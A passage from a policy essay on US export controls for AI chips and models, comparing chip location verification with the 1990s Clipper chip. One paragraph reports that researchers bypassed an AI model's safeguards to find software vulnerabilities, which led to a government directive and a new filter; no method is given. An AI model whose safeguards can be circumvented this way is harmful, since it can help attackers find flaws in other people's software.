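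That case doesn't compare well with AI chips, because a milling machine can go on making propellers for years, while an H100 supplies only its own compute. Chipmaking equipment is a closer match, since one smuggled machine could help a factory produce many thousands of chips.

The Soviet Union also wasted much of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Chinese companies have wasted some GPUs through stockpiling, but they are far better than the Soviets were at turning imported technology into products that sell. If Soviet inefficiency accounted for much of CoCom's effect, today's controls will have to achieve more by themselves. Galeev and Sastry also advise modest expectations, so in practice they are closer to the sceptics than their verdict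 suggests.

### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle a chip if it can use one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS tried to limit this with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

The rule applies even if a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after its chips arrive. Data centres that were already providing Chinese customers with more than the 12 million TPP limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The firm calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable, so companies may well dispute them.

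The limit, about 760 H200s, is small compared with the largest American clusters but enough for serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that fully training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processing on H800 chips. The H800 has roughly the H200's arithmetic speed, so 760 H200s could do the same amount of computing in about five months. A company could also rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, which would be clumsy for training one large model but would work well for running finished ones.

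Still, rented compute is easier to take away than a smuggled chip. Once an H100 is in Shenzhen, American officials have little hope of getting it back. A cloud provider can close an account immediately if it knows who the customer is. Enforcement therefore depends on whether providers can identify the customers behind shell companies, which smugglers already use to buy chips.

### Efficient models and copied weights

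Chip controls also weaken as developers learn to do more with the same hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a three-year-old result with about a twenty-third of the original compute.

Developers with more chips can use more efficient methods too, so gains in efficiency need not close the gap between American and Chinese companies. But those gains make it harder to keep China below a fixed level of AI ability. A government that fears a particular use of AI, such as finding flaws in other countries' software, can only count on chip controls to delay that use.

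Training also uses scarce chips to produce weights that anyone can copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them for public download, where no export office could have recalled them. But users need chips to run the copies, and serving a large model to millions of people takes a great many, so chip controls can still limit how widely a company deploys stolen or published weights.

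The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have controlled some model weights directly. As published in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS argued that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption also meant that BIS didn't have to license files that were already public, which it had once tried to do with encryption code.

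In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from the models, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. An alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

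Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, which Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported. Both models were back the next day.

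The technology news site TechCrunch compared the directive with the government's pursuit of PGP. Both involved export law and software, but PGP was already on computers around the world when Customs began its investigation. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company could withdraw the model from all its users at once. In that respect, a hosted model is more like a rented chip than a published program. The effect on Americans was closer to that of Netscape's export-grade browser. They lost access to the stronger product because the seller could not tell which users were foreign.

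The directive also faced the problem of foreign availability. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, Chinese users could already get the ability that prompted the directive from a Chinese model.

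## Is chip location verification a new Clipper chip?

Location verification means checking after a sale that a chip is still in a permitted country. It has less in common with Clipper than some critics suggest. Clipper gave the US government a way to listen to users' calls, while a location check shows roughly where a chip is but not what work it is doing. Proposals to switch chips off remotely are closer to Clipper, because they would give an outsider power over someone else's machine.

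### How Clipper worked, and why it failed

The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993. The chip sat inside a telephone and encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher the NSA had designed. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, so an attacker would have had to try about 16 million times as many keys as for DES.

Each Clipper chip also had a permanent key. The government split this key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury. Neither part was useful without the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a wiretap order could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their parts and decrypt the call. They could then decrypt every other call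 they had recorded from that chip, so only legal rules limited them to the calls the order covered.

Clipper was voluntary, but the government used export rules to encourage its adoption. In February 1994 it promised that companies could export Clipper products to most customers after a single review, while still restricting exports of other strong encryption. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held, and few Americans wanted one either. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper telephones and was the only large buyer.

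In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption without giving the government access. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field passed a test, but the test relied on a 16-bit checksum with only 65,536 possible values. A sender could generate random fields and try each one on their own chip until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the fake field, which contained no key that police could use. On the prototype computer card Blaze tested, which used the same access system, the search took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for most telephone calls but fast enough for email. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung showed that a user could avoid the long search by attaching one device's access field to another device's messages.

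### What Nvidia and CSIS take from Clipper

In its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued against "kill switches", built-in controls that let someone disable a GPU remotely, and used Clipper as a warning. The company wrote that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that could have let "malicious parties" tamper with its software, and that the system created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

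The first of these points doesn't fit Blaze's result. His attack threatened police access, and a user who exploited it gained privacy. Nvidia's point about central weaknesses is stronger. A thief who copied both agencies' key databases could have listened to any Clipper user, though nobody is known to have done so.

Blaze's work should be more worrying to supporters of chip tracking than to Nvidia's customers. It showed that a device's owner can find ways around an unwanted control. Someone who buys a smuggled AI chip may have it for years, with time to take it apart.

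*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Clipper set off a global backlash, that European and Asian companies sold alternatives on privacy grounds, and that American companies lost business. It sees "striking" parallels with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require ways to detect diverted chips.

CSIS names none of these foreign companies and gives no figure for the losses. Some companies roughly fit the description. Cybernetica, the Estonian firm, advertised products without backdoors, and in 1996 a subsidiary of Japan's NTT began selling chips that used triple DES, far stronger than the encryption American firms could easily export. But these companies benefited from the limits on American exports, and by 1996 Clipper had failed commercially. Clipper may well have made foreign buyers more suspicious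 of American products in general, but the evidence does not separate that effect from that of the export controls, which gave customers a more immediate reason to buy elsewhere.

China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 is a better example of lost trust. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. CSIS reports that the regulator cited American experts as claiming that the H20 could reveal users' locations or be remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old bill, so talk of tracking was enough to give Beijing a complaint. But Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so their reaction is a poor guide to how buyers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would respond.

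### How a chip can prove where it is

GPS signals are easy to fake and hard to receive inside a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead favoured locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to reply. The paper judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

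The chip stores a secret signing key, which its owner should not be able to read. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature proves which chip replied. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip that passes this test with a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond. Checks from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

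A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer because the signal can't be made to travel faster. According to CSIS, critics object that virtual private networks, proxies and artificial delays could defeat the checks. A virtual private network can disguise an internet address, but sending the signed reply through one only adds to the delay. Artificial delays could mislead a system that tried to calculate a chip's exact position, but not one that only calculated the chip's maximum possible distance.

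This protection has two weaknesses. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which would raise the 1,000 km limit to about 1,500 km. More seriously, someone who extracted the signing key could install it in a computer in Singapore that would respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced opponents could fake an approved location.

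The system would be cheap by industry standards. CSIS cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million of data-centre revenue about every 15 minutes. CSIS also report critics' warnings of heavy engineering costs and a design cycle of two to three years, but these apply mainly to new hardware. Developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026).

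### What a location check would miss

CSET's 2026 study compared five ways of locating a chip: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls "ping-based", met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

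Even the better method is imprecise. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, and the server must receive a reply within about a third of a millisecond to achieve that. A 20-mile accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres or nearby places on opposite sides of a border.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would therefore do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checks on users and uses as well as location, all of which could be ready in about a year.

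A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because cloud companies leave some chips switched off and some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons. BIS would have to decide how long to wait for a reply before investigating. If the chip had gone to China, BIS would have a lead for tracing the seller, but it could not recover the chip or stop it working. Feldgoise says that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much.

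### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study stronger measures, such as tamper protection and ways to throttle a chip's performance. The government could require such measures within two years.

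The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". That term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Commerce could therefore accept an audit instead of a tracking feature.

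Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise inspections, and that owners with advance warning could move incriminating equipment. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British think tank, describes smugglers showing inspectors replica servers that don't work. An inspector could catch this by making each chip sign a cryptographic challenge, which would reintroduce some of the tracking technology into the audit.

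The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, he said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. Still, the H100 demonstration makes his account easier to believe.

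Supporters deny that the bill would create a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting what a chip does outside a set area). That answers the charge that Congress is ordering a kill switch, but the clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

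In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed and that he agreed on 3 December. According to Faisal, Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December the Act was not law, and negotiators were still expected to release the final defence bill.

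### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

In its 2025 post, Nvidia accepted some kinds of monitoring and distinguished hardware kill switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user". That December it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

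For these customers the software is no longer optional, although it still isn't a kill switch. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs, under 2% of the roughly seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to a provider that refuses. It also reports that the signed self-reporting behind the tool works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, the tool would miss the H100s and H200s in the smuggling case prosecutors announced in December 2025.

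### How close are the parallels?

Researchers have also proposed operating licences for chips. A licence would be a signed file that allows a chip to run for a set time or amount of work. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner got a new licence. A smuggled chip would therefore become useless without anyone having to find it. The table compares this idea and the others with Clipper.

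| Mechanism | What it reveals | Who holds the keys | Can it stop the chip? | Can buyers refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The content of calls | Two government agencies | No, but it rejects calls without a valid access field | Yes |
| Site audit | Which chips are present that day | No special keys needed | No | Only by not buying, if Commerce requires it |
| Delay-based check | The chip's identity and greatest possible distance | The chip holds its signing key | No | Only by not buying, if Commerce requires it |
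| Remote disabling | Depends on the design | Whoever can send the command | Yes | Depends on the law or seller |
| Operating licence | That the chip is still in use, and perhaps how much | Whoever issues licences | Yes, when the licence expires | Depends on the law or seller |

A thief with Clipper's keys could have read private conversations, whereas a thief with a chip's location key could fake that chip's position but could not read its owner's data. A thief with a key for remote disabling might shut down many data centres at once, and a failure at the licence office could do the same to customers who had broken no rules. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure therefore applies much more to remote disabling and licensing than to a location check.

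CNAS (2025) proposed that location checks should require a chip's owner to prove only that the chip is not in China, which would reveal less than a continuous record of its position. Critics cited by CSIS fear that a badly designed tool could still give hackers a new way into a data centre.

Clipper left people more choice than location checks on American AI chips would. Americans could use other encryption, and foreigners could buy from someone else. A foreign company that objected to the location checks would have few good substitutes for the chips. That makes the checks harder to avoid, but it may also make buyers resent them more. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because of worries about American control through its software. Those worries are about losing the use of the aircraft, so they are more relevant to disabling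 chips remotely than to tracking them.

Foreign buyers may still suspect that tracking is a first step toward disabling chips. Once chips have to report regularly, requiring them to stop working when they fail to report would take less new engineering, and the original Chip Security Act already called for a study of throttling. The clause on kill switches limits how officials can interpret this Act, but a later Congress could pass a different law.
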